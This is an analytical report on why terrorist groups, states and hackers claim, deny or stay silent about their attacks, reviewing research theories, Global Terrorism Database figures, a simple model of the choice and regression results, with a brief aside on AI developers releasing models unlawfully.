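# Why Violent Actors Claim or Hide Their Attacks, and When AI Developers Would Announce a Forbidden Release

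## What counts as a claim, and how rare claims have become

A claim of responsibility, or "claim", is a statement by an actor that it carried out an act. Armed groups issue claims after bombings, shootings and kidnappings, and scholars of terrorism have long treated them as almost part of the act itself. On the usual account, terrorists hurt some people in order to tell many others what they want and what will happen if they are refused. In *The Strategic Logic of Credit Claiming*, the political scientists Abrahms and Conrad describe this as the dominant view in their field, but by their count only about one in seven terrorist attacks between 1970 and 2011 had a claim. That low rate is a problem for the dominant view, because a government can hardly redress the grievance of an attacker it cannot identify.

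Their opening example is the bombing of the AMIA, the Jewish community centre in Buenos Aires. On 18 July 1994 a van full of ammonium nitrate fertiliser and fuel oil exploded in front of the building and killed 85 people. It remains the deadliest terrorist attack in Argentina's history. Argentine, US and Israeli officials accuse a member of Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed movement, of carrying it out, but Hezbollah never took credit.

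Specialists had noticed the mismatch between theory and record by 1997, when three of them wrote about it in the same issue of the journal *Terrorism and Political Violence*. Wright summarizes their positions in *Why Do Terrorists Claim Credit?*. Bruce Hoffman argued that the prevailing theories of terrorism could not explain the growing number of unclaimed attacks, and that the field had to revise its basic assumptions. Dennis Pluchinsky wanted a new approach in both security policy and scholarship. David Rapoport wrote that scholars had concentrated on the people who made the most claims, usually secular rebels, and had treated them as representative of all terrorists. Those rebels had inherited a nineteenth-century doctrine, "propaganda of the deed", under which the claim was the main thing that set a terrorist apart from a criminal. If Rapoport was right, the communication theory may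 describe the groups it was based on quite well but fail to explain most attacks.

A developer that breaks a law, treaty, licence or official order by releasing an AI model, or the trained parameters that let anyone copy and run it, also chooses whether to claim the release or stay silent. There is almost no direct evidence on how developers would choose, so research on armed groups can inform the question mostly by analogy.

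### Claim, denial, silence, attribution

The literature uses its terms loosely, which blurs distinctions that are important to the argument. Abrahms and Conrad call an attack "anonymous" when no group takes credit for it, even if investigators believe they know who did it, as in Buenos Aires. Small Wars Journal's *Claimed or Unclaimed* (2026), an analysis of recent incident data, often uses "attributed" for attacks that the perpetrators themselves claimed.

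A claim is a statement by an actor that it carried out an act. The political scientist Aaron Hoffman (2010), in *Voice and silence*, calls making a claim "credit-taking" and defines it as announcing one's responsibility. The definition doesn't require the statement to be true, so a false claim still counts and still raises the claim rate, which is the share of attacks in a dataset, or of one group's attacks, that have a claim.

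A denial is an actor's statement that it did not carry out the act. An actor that says nothing either way is silent. Attribution is a judgement by someone other than the perpetrator (a court, an intelligence service, a journalist) about who carried out the act. An unclaimed attack is one for which no one has claimed responsibility, whatever investigators have since concluded.

The Buenos Aires attack drew a denial, an attribution and possibly a claim. Hezbollah denied the accusation against its member, calling it "categorically false". In 2006 an Argentine judge issued international arrest warrants for a former Iranian diplomat and several other men, which is about as formal as attribution gets. Ansar Allah, a group allied with Hezbollah, reportedly said it was responsible. Abrahms and Conrad count the attack as unclaimed, as do most accounts, but that label depends on how much weight one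 gives to the report about Ansar Allah.

Datasets distinguish poorly between silence and denial. The main source for research on claims is the Global Terrorism Database (GTD), a list of attacks since 1970 that researchers at the University of Maryland compile from news reports. Under its coding rules, reproduced in *Modification Of Gtd From Flat File Format To Olap For Data Mining* (Singh and Bhasin, 2011), coders enter 1 if a group or person claimed the attack, 0 if nobody did, and −9 if they cannot tell. None of the fields on claims records a denial, so a group that publicly disowns a bombing and a group that never mentions it are both coded 0. Abrahms and Conrad write that leaders "generally deny" their operatives' attacks, but the counts can show only that leaders rarely claim them. Evidence of active denial has to come from case studies, such as Abrahms and Conrad's study of the Taliban.

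Silence differs from denial, though some researchers would group the two together. American University's *Terrorists Strategically Avoid Credit for Attacks* summarises a paper by Erin Kearns, Brendan Conlon and Joseph Young, who call it a "lie by omission" when a group carries out an attack and neither claims it nor blames anyone else. Silence does leave the audience uninformed, but unlike a denial, it asserts nothing that later evidence could prove false. A silent group can also claim the attack later without contradicting itself, which a group that has denied it cannot do.

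The GTD records the perpetrator's name separately from any claim of responsibility, and another field marks whether the identification is uncertain. Coders mark the name as unconfirmed if an official only voices a suspicion, but not if an official takes a definite position based on intelligence. They also treat the name as confirmed when the group itself claims the attack, unless the news source says that the authorities doubt the claim. A named perpetrator in the database may therefore rest on the word of the group, a government, or an outside analyst.

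Unclaimed attacks therefore commonly still have a confident attribution. Kearns (2019), in *When to take credit for terrorism?*, examined attacks in 160 countries between 1998 and 2016 and found that the vast majority were unclaimed, but about half of those were attributed to a specific group. *Predicting Novel Terrorism*, by Lampe, Herschinger and colleagues, used 93,110 attacks from the GTD for 2005 to 2016, of which 42,252 (45 percent) had a known perpetrator. That share is more than three times the usual estimates of the claim rate, but lower than Kearns's finding suggests. If one attack in eight has a claim and half of the rest have an attribution, about 56 percent should have a name attached. The gap may come from the different years or from different rules about which names count as a specific group.

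Either way, attribution explains some of the puzzle. A claim adds less when the target already knows who attacked it, perhaps from the choice of victim or a familiar method. The GTD's rules let coders infer that an attack was meant to send a message even if the perpetrators made no statement, based on the nature of the target or weapon or on the perpetrators' past behaviour. But according to figures from Lampe and colleagues, more than half of all attacks had no known perpetrator, so attribution can't explain the puzzle in those cases.

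### How claims reach the public

The GTD's coders sort claims by channel: letter, call after the attack, call before it, e-mail, note at the scene, video, post on a website or blog, in person, other, and unknown. A claim can precede the attack, as when a caller warns of a bomb. The coders record the channel partly because it may help in checking whether a claim is authentic. They also note whether anyone has confirmed the claim and whether several groups made competing claims.

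Abrahms and Conrad hold that claims typically come from a group's leaders or at least have their consent, and Small Wars Journal likewise describes official spokespeople as the normal route. The GTD accepts a claim from any "group or person", so its count of claims is close to, but not the same as, a measure of what leaders decide.

### The long-run figures

Wright collected the older estimates and added his own for 1998 to 2004. When these are compared with later counts, claiming appears to have fallen sharply and then partly recovered. The most recent rows use data from the Global Terrorism Trends and Analysis Center (GTTAC), which keeps a separate record of incidents.

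| Years | Share of attacks with a claim | Data | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1970s | 61% | Studies from 1985 and 1997 | Wright |
| Following decade | 40% | Studies from 1985 and 1997 | Wright |
| Late 1990s to 2004 | 14.5% | GTD | Wright |
| 1998–2011 | 12.4% | GTD | American University |
| 2018–2022 | 8–13% a year | GTTAC | Small Wars Journal |
| 2023–2024 | Sharp rise, no percentage given | GTTAC | Small Wars Journal |

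Wright counts 1,034 claimed attacks among 6,759, which is 15.3 percent rather than 14.5 percent. The lower figure may include in its total the attacks he dropped because coders could not establish whether a claim existed. More importantly, investigators could confirm only half of the claims from those years, so about 7 percent of attacks had a confirmed claim.

The conclusion that claims are now rare seems well supported. The two GTD figures for the years since 1998 are close to each other, and the figures from GTTAC's separate record for 2018 to 2022 are, if anything, lower.

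The size of the fall is much less certain, because the big drop coincides with a change in data source. The figures of 61 percent for the 1970s and 40 percent for the 1980s come from studies that predate the GTD, and the GTD does not seem to contain a fall on that scale. Abrahms and Conrad's one in seven covers 1970 to 2011, and it is barely higher than the 12.4 percent for the last fourteen years of that period. If groups had claimed the GTD's attacks at the earlier rates in the 1970s and 1980s, the average over the four decades should be well above one in seven. However, this comparison is weakened by the GTD's thinner early records. Singh and Bhasin report that every case has at least 45 variables while recent ones have more than 120, so a missing entry about a claim could easily be mistaken for the absence of a claim.

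Changes in data collection probably explain part of the drop. For the years 1998 to 2008 alone, the GTD's compilers reviewed more than 3.5 million news articles from 25,000 sources. An article in Diplomatic Courier describes the automated searches they have since adopted, with software that removes near-identical stories. Searches this broad pick up small attacks, such as a pipe bomb outside a provincial police post that gets two lines in a local paper. Often nobody will have claimed such an attack, and if somebody did, the report may not mention it. A list that relied on prominent coverage would contain a larger share of the hijackings and kidnappings that groups staged for publicity. Measuring how much of the drop this explains would require recounting the attacks of the 1970s with today's methods.

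The change in counting is unlikely to account for the whole decline. People who followed terrorism in the 1990s noticed at the time that large attacks were going unclaimed more often. An opinion piece in the Los Angeles Times (1996) called the new silence a clear departure from the familiar pattern and pointed to a bombed airliner, an attack on US military housing in Saudi Arabia and explosions on Moscow's transit system. Two years later, after the bombings of US embassies in East Africa, The Christian Science Monitor's *Age of Anonymous Terrorism* contrasted the attackers of that time with the Red Brigades and Black September, groups of the 1970s that wanted people to know and fear their names. Kearns has made the same observation about many of the deadliest attacks. These are impressions from famous cases, not counts, but better coverage of pipe bombs cannot explain them. The evidence best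 fits a real decline of unknown size combined with a change in counting.

The decline has also been interrupted. Small Wars Journal reports a sharp rise in claimed attacks in 2023 and 2024 and attributes most of it to the Hamas attacks on Israel of 7 October 2023 and the regional fighting that followed. Hamas, Hezbollah, the Houthis in Yemen and allied militias in Iraq and Syria repeatedly struck Israeli and US targets and often claimed the attacks. The article gives no yearly percentages, but the rise can be roughly checked against its breakdown of attacks by tactic, which adds up to about 53,800 attacks with a claim rate of 18.5 percent. The article does not say which years this total covers, but no combination of years at 8 to 13 percent could produce that rate, so the rate in 2023 and 2024 must have been well above the earlier range.

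The article attributes the rise to one conflict rather than to a general change in how terrorists behave, which seems right. Claim rates differ widely between groups and places. In Wright's data for 1998 to 2004, groups claimed a majority of the attacks in North America and none of those in Central Asia. The worldwide rate can therefore change a lot when fighting shifts between regions, even if no group changes its habits.

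## Theories of why attackers claim, deny or say nothing

Claim rates differ so much between groups and places that a theory has to predict which attacks an actor will claim, as well as explain why claims are rare. Scholars have taken most of their explanations from older theories of why groups attack, and they disagree mainly about whose reaction the attacker cares about: the target government, potential supporters, God, a foreign sponsor, or the people who will hunt the attacker down.

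### Claims as costly signals

A group too weak to defeat a government may still get its way by convincing the government that resistance will be damaging. Threats alone won't do this, because a group with no weapons and little resolve could make the same threats. Kydd and Walter, in *The Strategies of Terrorism* (2006), argue that violence is convincing because it is a "costly signal", one that a weaker or less committed group could not or would not imitate. They imagine al-Qaida telling the United States on 10 September 2001 that it would kill 3,000 Americans unless US troops left Saudi Arabia. The threat might have worried some officials, but it would have had far less effect than the attacks did.

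*Taking Responsibility* (Min 2013) treats a claim as a second costly signal, added to the attack itself. A group that claims an attack tells the government whom to pursue, risks disgusting the public, and gives up the fear that an unknown attacker inspires. In return it can explain its grievances, look formidable, and attract recruits and money. After a bomb exploded outside a court in Manila in 2006, a group named Kawal ng Pilipinas used its claim to demand the president's resignation and the abolition of the electoral commission. The Basque separatist group ETA had killed a taxi driver, but denied it in 1985 to avoid a quarrel with the church after it emerged that he was a cousin of the bishop of Bilbao.

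Whether claiming an attack helps the attacker more than it hurts depends on what the violence is for. Kydd and Walter distinguish five strategies, and Min derives a prediction about claims from each.

| Strategy | What the attackers want | Predicted claims | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attrition | To convince the government that its policy will keep costing it | High | The government must know who is attacking and what they want |
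| Intimidation | To convince the population that the attackers can punish disobedience and the state cannot stop them | Low | An unknown attacker is more frightening |
| Provocation | To draw the government into indiscriminate violence that radicalizes the population | Low | A state that cannot identify its attacker is more likely to hit the wrong people |
| Spoiling | To wreck a peace process by discrediting the moderates | Low | Each side suspects the other of bad faith |
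| Outbidding | To show more resolve than rival groups | High | Supporters must know whom to back |

Min uses these strategies to make predictions that can be tested against attack data. Claims should be more common after suicide attacks and attacks with many casualties, because these do the most for a group's reputation. Separatists should claim attacks more often than revolutionaries and jihadists do. Claims should be rarer before elections and peace summits. They should be more common just after another claimed attack, when rivals are anxious to catch up and the group that made the earlier claim sees little extra danger in claiming again.

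Wright adds that claims are also aimed at the group's future recruits. Someone considering a suicide mission may want to be sure that the group will acknowledge the death and explain what it was for. A group that stays silent about its dead may therefore find it harder to recruit the next bomber. According to The National Interest's *Why Terrorists Do—and Don't—Take Credit for Attacks*, the bomber's family can also gain money and notoriety from the claim, and then speak publicly in support of the group's cause.

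The signalling theory is hard to refute. Min regards intimidation as an element of all terrorism, and intimidation favours silence, which would explain why claims are rare. But he also expects groups to claim their most frightening attacks, because a reputation for such attacks intimidates people too. Either choice after a single massacre would fit the theory, so testing it requires checking whether claim rates rise with the death toll across many attacks. Some specialists would not expect them to rise. Bruce Hoffman argued in 1997 that groups feel freer to plan very bloody attacks if they don't intend to claim them. Rapoport thought that groups were more likely to conceal their responsibility the stronger they were relative to their opponents. Wright objects that Rapoport was generalizing from states, which are a poor model for small armed groups.

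The prediction about spoiling also needs a qualification, because Kydd and Walter's spoilers want the enemy to distrust the moderates on the spoilers' own side. The enemy doesn't have to learn which group was responsible, but it has to believe that the attack came from that side, since a bomb that could have come from anyone would do less harm to the talks.

### Competition for supporters

Aaron Hoffman builds his theory on the outbidding strategy. Armed groups depend on sympathizers for money, recruits and shelter, and sympathizers want to reward the group that carried out a particular attack. If only one group is active, they know whom to reward. Each additional group makes this harder to work out, so groups use claims to distinguish themselves from those that had no part in the violence. Hoffman therefore predicts that attacks are more likely to be claimed when more groups are active in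 the same theatre of operations. He also concludes that governments could weaken terrorist groups by interfering with communication between them and their supporters.

Competition can also explain false claims. Wright describes two Palestinian networks, in northern Samaria and Jenin, that carried out nine suicide bombings in 2000 and 2001. Each frequently claimed attacks that the other may have carried out, to deprive it of public support. Min mentions a suicide bombing of a bus that at least four organizations claimed.

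But the number of groups is a crude measure of competition, because two groups in the same country compete only if they draw on the same pool of supporters. Wright cites research that attributes most of the competition among Palestinians to a feud between two organizations, Fatah and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. The theory also explains little about groups without rivals. ETA seemed to have no rivals in its territory, yet by Min's account it still claimed about half of its attacks, so something other than competition must explain which attacks it claimed.

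Outbidding is also in doubt as a theory of violence. Conrad and Greene (2015) noted that most tests had found limited support for the idea that competition leads to more attacks, and proposed that it leads instead to more shocking or innovative ones. *Tug of War*, a more recent paper, argues that competition can also discourage violence, and that even the most competitive group may hold back if it expects no pushback from its rivals. The two effects could then cancel out in the averages. This work concerns violence, but a similar problem could affect claims. A small group with no hope of catching up with a dominant rival might gain very little by claiming a pipe bomb, so a study that measures competition only by counting groups could miss a real effect.

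### Religion and political aims

In the 1990s many researchers attributed attackers' growing silence to religion. They argued that secular groups use violence to communicate with people and so have to identify themselves, while religious groups regard violence as a duty to God, who already knows who did it. In this view, the religious group's attack is an end in itself, so religious groups should claim fewer attacks than secular ones.

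Abrahms and Conrad reply that religious groups also want things from governments, such as money, territory and the release of prisoners. The Hamas charter calls for the liberation of Palestine as well as for Islam as a way of life, and God's knowing who planted a bomb does not make Israel withdraw. Abrahms and Conrad also cite earlier research that found Islamist groups in Israel claimed a larger share of their attacks than secular groups did. Religious groups may have a particular reason to claim suicide attacks, since Wright suggests that a claimed suicide attack demonstrates a religion's hold over its followers.

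A more plausible version of the argument replaces faith with political aims. Min reasons that separatists want a negotiated settlement, so the government has to know who they are and what they want. They may also have to live next to that government afterwards, so they have reason to limit their violence, and limited violence is easier to admit to. A group that wants to destroy the government has no use for negotiations with it and less reason to explain itself. Many jihadist groups have that aim, so observers could easily mistake an effect of sweeping aims for an effect of religion.

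Wright's theory of political motives gives another reason for groups with limited aims to claim their attacks. A violent wing can make a government more willing to deal with moderates in the same movement, but only if the government connects the violence with that movement.

The distinction between limited and sweeping aims doesn't always predict whether a group will claim an attack. In May 2012 two bombs in Damascus killed more than 55 people, and two days later the al-Nusra Front, a little-known suspected jihadist group, claimed them in a video. Al-Nusra opposed the Syrian president and did not want a settlement with him. But it was new, and a new group's need to become known may outweigh its reasons for silence.

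### Retaliation, press freedom and sponsors

The simplest reason for attackers to stay silent is fear of retaliation. Wright predicts that groups will claim attacks less often where the government is unpredictable or free to retaliate brutally, and more often where laws and stable institutions restrain it. Western Europe's Marxist and separatist groups could claim attacks knowing that a democracy would probably respond with police and courts. A claim may also add little when a government is close to collapse, because each unexplained explosion makes the government look incompetent anyway.

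But some groups want the government to overreact, because a massacre by the army can bring them more recruits than a communiqué would. Min argues that these groups have a reason to stay silent, since a government that knows who attacked it can retaliate selectively. A group may therefore stay silent either because it fears retaliation or because it wants to provoke indiscriminate retaliation.

The two motives would produce different patterns of claims across political systems. If fear is the main reason for silence, claims should become steadily rarer as governments become more repressive. If provocation is the main reason, claims should be rarest in the middle of the range. Provocation works best against governments there, because a very restrained state won't alienate the population and a very brutal one may destroy the group. Min offers two competing predictions, one that claims are more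 likely in democracies and another that they follow a U-shape, with the fewest claims at intermediate levels of democracy. Under both, claims become more common from intermediate to high levels of democracy, but the predictions conflict at lower levels.

Repressive governments also tend to control the press, which complicates any comparison of claim rates. Avdan and Hoffman, in *Communication Technology, Press Freedom, and Claims of Responsibility for Acts of Terrorism*, object that existing studies focus on whether groups are willing to claim attacks and neglect whether they have the opportunity. If no newspaper will print a claim, the group may not bother to make one, or may make one that never reaches a database. A low claim rate under a dictatorship could therefore result from attackers' fear, press censorship, or both.

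A foreign sponsor might also press a group to stay silent, because a state that arms or finances a group risks international condemnation if the world connects it with the group's attacks. Abrahms and Conrad note that a theory about strength also predicts fewer claims, since a group with a state behind it has less need to claim attacks to look powerful. Evidence that sponsored groups claim less would therefore not show which explanation was right. But Abrahms and Conrad's own estimates weakly suggest that sponsored groups claim more.

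One possible reason is that a sponsor does not always benefit from silence. If nobody claims an attack, investigators may keep looking until they reach the sponsor. A claim by the client group gives them a culprit and lets the sponsor deny any part in the decision. A sponsor may therefore prefer that its client claim the attack, and the theory would need to include the conditions under which it does.

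### Leaders who disown their subordinates

All the theories so far treat a group as a single decision-maker that attacks and then decides whether to claim the attack. Abrahms and Conrad think this is a mistake. In their theory, one set of people usually chooses the target and another decides whether to claim the attack.

Abrahms and Conrad start from what economists call a principal-agent problem, the difficulty leaders have in making subordinates do what they want. Recruits may exaggerate their skills and commitment to get into a group, then pursue their own ends once inside. Abrahms and Conrad expect low-ranking members in particular to attack civilians more often than their leaders would like. These members are usually younger and have seen less of the political damage such attacks do. They have fewer resources, and an unguarded market is easier to attack than an army base. They may also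 gain status among their peers through violence, while a leader already has status.

On this theory, leaders object to attacks on civilians because they expect such attacks to backfire. Abrahms and Conrad cite research in which attacks on civilians hardened the target population's resolve, made concessions less likely, eroded popular support and shortened the group's life. Supervising every operation would require meetings and messages that would expose the group to the police, so leaders delegate the choice of targets and lose some control over it. They keep much more control over official statements, which they can use to limit the damage.

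If this theory is right, leaders should claim fewer attacks on civilians than on soldiers and officials, at least when they can plausibly deny involvement. Rival groups should compete more to claim attacks on military targets than attacks on civilians. Large organizations should claim a smaller share of their attacks, because their leaders have to delegate more.

Abrahms and Conrad use private evidence to answer the objection that leaders condemn attacks on civilians in public while ordering them in private. In documents that US forces took from Osama bin Laden's compound in 2011, al-Qaida's leaders write to each other and to allied groups about the need to reduce civilian casualties, mostly among Muslims. The political scientist Jacob Shapiro examined 108 biographies of terrorists and found that 44 percent contained examples of leaders punishing subordinates, generally for tactical mistakes.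 This is good evidence that leaders and operatives often disagree, but weaker evidence that such a disagreement explains why a group stayed silent about a particular attack.

The prediction about civilians could hold even if no subordinate disobeyed. A leader might order the bombing of a market to frighten the population or derail an election, knowing that a claim would disgust potential supporters. The leader would then keep quiet, just as if a subordinate had acted alone. A lower claim rate for attacks on civilians would support the idea that groups fear a backlash, but it could not show who chose the target. The prediction about size has a similar weakness. As Abrahms and Conrad acknowledge, small groups might claim more because they are weak and want to look strong.

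The theory also assumes that attacking civilians hurts a group politically, which specialists dispute. Kydd and Walter define terrorism as violence against civilians and say that it "often works". They cite the political scientist Robert Pape's finding that substantial concessions closely followed half of all suicide campaigns between 1980 and 2003. Wright points out that Pape looked only at cases where groups had used suicide attacks, which limits the conclusions he can draw. Abrahms and Conrad say that most studies support their view but list several that do not. Their theory depends more on what leaders believe than on who is right, because a leader who thinks that killing civilians will bring concessions has a reason to claim the attack.

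Neither this theory nor the others explain much about when a leader who wants distance from an attack should deny it and when silence is enough. Min's examples suggest that the choice depends on whether people already suspect the group. After bombs on Madrid's trains killed almost 200 people in 2004, ETA quickly and vigorously denied responsibility, knowing that it was the main suspect and that the Spanish public was furious. ETA had not carried out the bombings, and silence would have looked like an admission. A group that nobody suspects would only draw attention to itself by denying an attack.

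### States and hackers

Research on cyberattacks has produced parallel theories that cover states as well as non-state groups. *Attribution and Secrecy in Cyberspace* (Poznansky and Perkoski, 2016) starts from three cases. China denied breaking into the US government's personnel office. Current and former US officials anonymously acknowledged that the United States was behind Stuxnet, the malware that damaged centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear plant. The Syrian Electronic Army, a non-state group, put its own logo on the websites it hacked.

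Poznansky and Perkoski distinguish two kinds of secrecy. An operation is clandestine if the attacker hides it until it is done, and covert if the attacker hides who was behind it. Cyberattacks almost have to be clandestine, because an announcement would let the victim fix the weakness the attacker planned to use. Whether to stay covert afterwards is a political decision.

In one theory, the decision depends first on whether the attacker needs the victim to do something. A spy who copies personnel files needs nothing from the victim, and might lose access to the network by claiming the operation. The same is true of a thief, or of a saboteur who just wants a machine to break. An attacker trying to coerce the victim can't threaten a specific attack without giving the victim a chance to prevent it, but can claim the last attack as proof that it is capable of another.

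However, a coercer may not need the victim to know its name. When hackers calling themselves the Guardians of Peace demanded that Sony Pictures withdraw a film, they had already stolen the company's e-mails and financial records. Leaking some of this material was enough to make their threat credible. North Korea, the main suspect, denied involvement, and the coercion still partly succeeded. Whether a coercer needs to claim an attack therefore depends on whether it is threatening to use something it already has or to attack again.

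The second factor is the type of attacker. Poznansky and Perkoski expect political hackers to claim attacks more often than states do, because people doubt the hackers' abilities and because a scattered group is harder to punish than a country. They expect criminals who want money to stay hidden. UConn Today's *Claiming Credit for Cyberattacks*, which summarizes the two researchers' later journal article, reports the same two factors: the goal of the attack and the type of attacker.

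Poznansky and Perkoski seem to overstate their argument that non-state groups would be foolish to act covertly. They cite the competing claims that terrorists make, but if weak groups gained as much from credit as the two suggest, terrorists should claim far more of their attacks than they do. Political hackers may be an exception, since they rarely kill anyone and have less reason to fear a backlash.

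An attacker can also claim an attack privately, by leaving a recognizable signature in the code or quietly telling the victim who it is. The attacker gives up the wider reputation that a public claim would bring, but the victim can make concessions without embarrassment and faces less pressure to retaliate. Poznansky and Perkoski cite the political scientist Austin Carson, who found that rival states often cooperate to keep an operation secret because both want to avoid escalation. Carson and Keren Yarhi-Milo argue that a covert act can still send a message if the target can read it.

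This possibility makes the theory hard to test. When a victim says it doesn't know who attacked it, outsiders can't tell whether it is pretending, as Poznansky and Perkoski admit. Some attacks recorded as unclaimed may therefore have been claimed privately.

States can also respond without claiming or denying an attack. In *#SorryNotSorry*, Brown and Fazal observe that states accused of cyber operations typically refuse to comment or issue a "non-denial denial", a statement that sounds dismissive but doesn't actually deny responsibility. They argue that these responses serve two aims that seem to conflict, keeping the crisis stable and leaving open the possibility that the state was responsible.

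Even an innocent state can gain from refusing to comment on an accusation, because it enjoys some of the reputation for another country's impressive hacking without having to lie. A state might also refuse to comment on every accusation, in which case its refusal doesn't show whether any particular one is true.

*A sliding scale of secrecy* places attackers' and defenders' choices about what to disclose on a scale from silence to full publicity and attribution. Its case study is the cyberattacks that Iran and Israel carried out against each other in 2020 and 2021. An attacker who expects the victim to name it publicly has less to gain from hiding.

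### A small model of the choice

That last point applies well beyond cyberattacks, and a little algebra makes it clearer. The model below is an illustration original to this report, and its numbers are invented.

Suppose an actor has carried out an attack and must decide whether to claim it. Let R be the gain from being credited with the attack, S the punishment the actor faces if identified, and q the probability that others correctly identify the actor without a claim. If they do, the actor still gets a share g of R, where g is between 0 and 1. This share may be small if the identification comes late, if supporters don't trust the government, or if the actor's demands never reach the public.

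An actor that claims gets the full credit and the full punishment, R − S. An actor that stays silent gets nothing if nobody identifies it, and gR − S if somebody does, so silence is worth q(gR − S) on average. The punishment is the same whether the identification comes from a claim or from an investigator. Claiming is better when R − S is greater than q(gR − S), which rearranges to:

**R(1 − gq) > (1 − q)S**

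The left side is the credit the actor would lose by staying silent, and the right side is the punishment it would expect to avoid. If, for example, R = 4, S = 10 and g = 0.5, punishment hurts much more than credit helps, and an actor identified by others gets half the credit.

| Chance of identification without a claim (q) | Credit lost through silence | Punishment avoided through silence | Better choice |
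|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 3.6 | 8 | Silence |
| 0.5 | 3 | 5 | Silence |
| 0.75 | 2.5 | 2.5 | Equal |
| 0.8 | 2.4 | 2 | Claim |
| 1 | 2 | 0 | Claim |

Better detection can therefore produce more claims. As q rises, silence protects the actor less, and at q = 1 it offers no protection. The credit lost through silence also falls, but only to 2, because an actor identified by others never receives full credit. An actor that expects to be caught anyway then has reason to claim the attack and gain the remaining credit.

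This depends on g being less than 1. If g = 1, being identified by others brings the same credit and punishment as a claim, so the factor (1 − q) cancels out and the condition for claiming becomes R > S. An actor for whom credit outweighs punishment will claim, because claiming makes both certain. If punishment outweighs credit, the actor will stay silent, even with only a small chance of going unidentified. Detection does not affect the choice unless q reaches 1, when the two options are equal.

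The theories can be expressed in terms of these quantities. Competition for supporters raises R, and a government that obeys its own laws lowers S. If an unknown attacker frightens people more, as Min suggests, silence has a value, A, for as long as it lasts, and the right side of the condition becomes (1 − q)(S + A). With A = 3, the actor at q = 0.8 goes back to silence, because the right side is now 2.6 and the left side is 2.4. In Abrahms and Conrad's theory, leaders lose support by claiming an attack on civilians. R is then negative and the condition fails at every q, so they never claim such attacks.

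Kearns finds that about half of unclaimed attacks are attributed to a specific group, which might suggest that q is about 0.5, where the example favours silence. But attributions can be wrong. Min finds that more than two-thirds of the attributions for unclaimed attacks are uncertain, counting only those whose certainty was recorded. Unclaimed attacks would also understate q for attacks as a whole if attackers who expected to be identified had already claimed theirs.

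A higher claim rate doesn't necessarily mean more attacks. Suppose the attack itself is worth 5 to the actor, apart from any credit. At q = 0.2, the actor attacks and stays silent, for a total of 3.4. At q = 0.8, claiming would be its best option after an attack, but the total would be −1, so it doesn't attack. Better detection could therefore deter many attacks while raising the claim rate among those that still take place.

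The result depends on the assumption that claiming an attack doesn't increase the punishment. At q = 0.8, claiming is better than silence by only 0.4, so silence would be better again if a claim added 0.5 to the punishment. This could happen if prosecutors used the claim as a confession, or if a public boast forced the target to retaliate. Carson's work on secrecy gives a reason to expect claims to increase punishment between states, because a government that has privately identified its attacker may prefer to do nothing as long as the attacker keeps quiet.

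## What the attack databases show

Researchers test these theories by comparing thousands of attacks. They start from a table with one row per attack. One column records whether anyone claimed the attack, and the others describe the target, the deaths, the tactics, the country and, if known, the group. They then fit a regression, which estimates how much each feature changes the chance of a claim when the other features stay the same.

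Because the outcome is a yes or a no, most of them use logistic regression, which works with odds. If p is the probability of a claim, the odds are p/(1 − p), and the model has the form:

**ln(p/(1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁ × (civilian target) + b₂ × (deaths) + …**

A feature with coefficient b multiplies the odds of a claim by e raised to the power b. In one of Abrahms and Conrad's models, the coefficient for a civilian target is −0.39, which multiplies the odds by about 0.68. If an attack has a 16.45 percent chance of a claim, this reduces the odds from 0.197 to about 0.133, which is a chance of 11.8 percent.

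Researchers usually add "fixed effects" for regions, countries or years, so that they are not just comparing, say, Israel with Thailand. They also adjust their margins of error because attacks by the same group, or in the same country, are not independent. For example, if a group never claims its attacks, a thousand of its bombings are closer to one piece of evidence than to a thousand.

| Study | Attacks | Place and years | Source of attacks | Share claimed |
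|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffman | 356 | Israeli theatre, 1968–2004 | ITERATE | 56% |
| Wright | 6,759 | 136 countries, 1998–2004 | GTD | 15.3% |
| Min | 26,756 | World, 1998–2011 | GTD | 12.9% |
| Abrahms and Conrad | 21,959 | World, 1977–2011 | GTD | 13.1% |

ITERATE is a dataset of transnational attacks, which involve more than one country. The other three studies in the table use overlapping years of the GTD, so they do not independently confirm each other. Min reports that the GTD has recorded claims consistently only since 1998. Abrahms and Conrad could use only attacks known to be either claimed or unclaimed, so most of the attacks they studied probably date from 1998 or later, and their figure of one in seven is weak evidence about the 1970s.

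A few countries also dominate the worldwide figures. Iraq accounts for 23 percent of the attacks in Min's data and has a claim rate of 4.3 percent. Israel accounts for 2 percent and has a claim rate of 56.9 percent, close to the 56 percent in Hoffman's older data from a different source. Israel does seem to be unusual, so generalizing from it is risky.

Kearns replaced the yes/no outcome with three categories: attacks that were claimed, attacks that were attributed but not claimed, and attacks that were neither. A yes/no code combines the last two, so it treats a bombing that everyone blames on a particular group the same as one that nobody can attribute.

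### Civilian and military targets

Abrahms and Conrad found claims for 1,115 of 6,778 attacks on military and government targets (16.45 percent) and for 1,758 of 15,181 attacks on civilians (11.58 percent). The civilian rate is about 30 percent lower, and it was still 29 percent lower when they controlled for deaths, tactics, state repression and the number of active groups, so those factors explain almost none of the gap.

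The result is weaker when the model includes characteristics of the group. Abrahms and Conrad took these from Big Allied and Dangerous, a dataset covering nearly 400 groups. Matching the attacks to that dataset left 6,768 in one model and 8,069 in another. The civilian coefficient shrank from about −0.4 to about −0.25, and in the larger sample it was significant only at the 10 percent level, looser than the usual 5 percent.

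A theory about leaders disowning their subordinates can only be tested on attacks by groups that have leaders. Abrahms and Conrad's full sample must include many attacks with no known perpetrator, because its overall claim rate is almost the same as in Min's data, where more than half of the attacks have no named group. Among Min's attacks with a named group, the claim rate is 28.7 percent. Individuals or criminals probably carried out some of the attacks with no named group. If those attacks mostly hit civilians, they would widen the gap even though no leader had kept quiet.

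The smaller samples could be biased in the opposite direction, though. A group that doesn't claim its attack is probably easier to identify after an ambush of soldiers than after a bombing in a market. If so, the samples that require a named group are missing the attacks on civilians that leaders disowned most successfully, and the true gap is larger than −0.25 implies. It isn't possible to tell from the published figures which error is bigger.

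One very active group, the Taliban, also contributes to the result. When Abrahms and Conrad removed its 1,525 attacks from a model without controls, the coefficients implied claim rates of about 14.6 percent for military and government targets and 11.7 percent for civilian ones. The difference is still statistically significant, but the civilian rate is only about a fifth lower.

Abrahms and Conrad define civilian targets broadly, including businesses, telecommunications and utilities as well as private citizens, schools and journalists. A group may be willing to claim an attack on a gas pipeline. The Baloch Republican Army, a separatist group in Pakistan, claimed 27 of the 29 attacks on utilities in Min's data. Counting such attacks as civilian probably makes the gap look smaller than it would for attacks on people. Abrahms and Conrad report that other definitions did not change their main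 conclusions.

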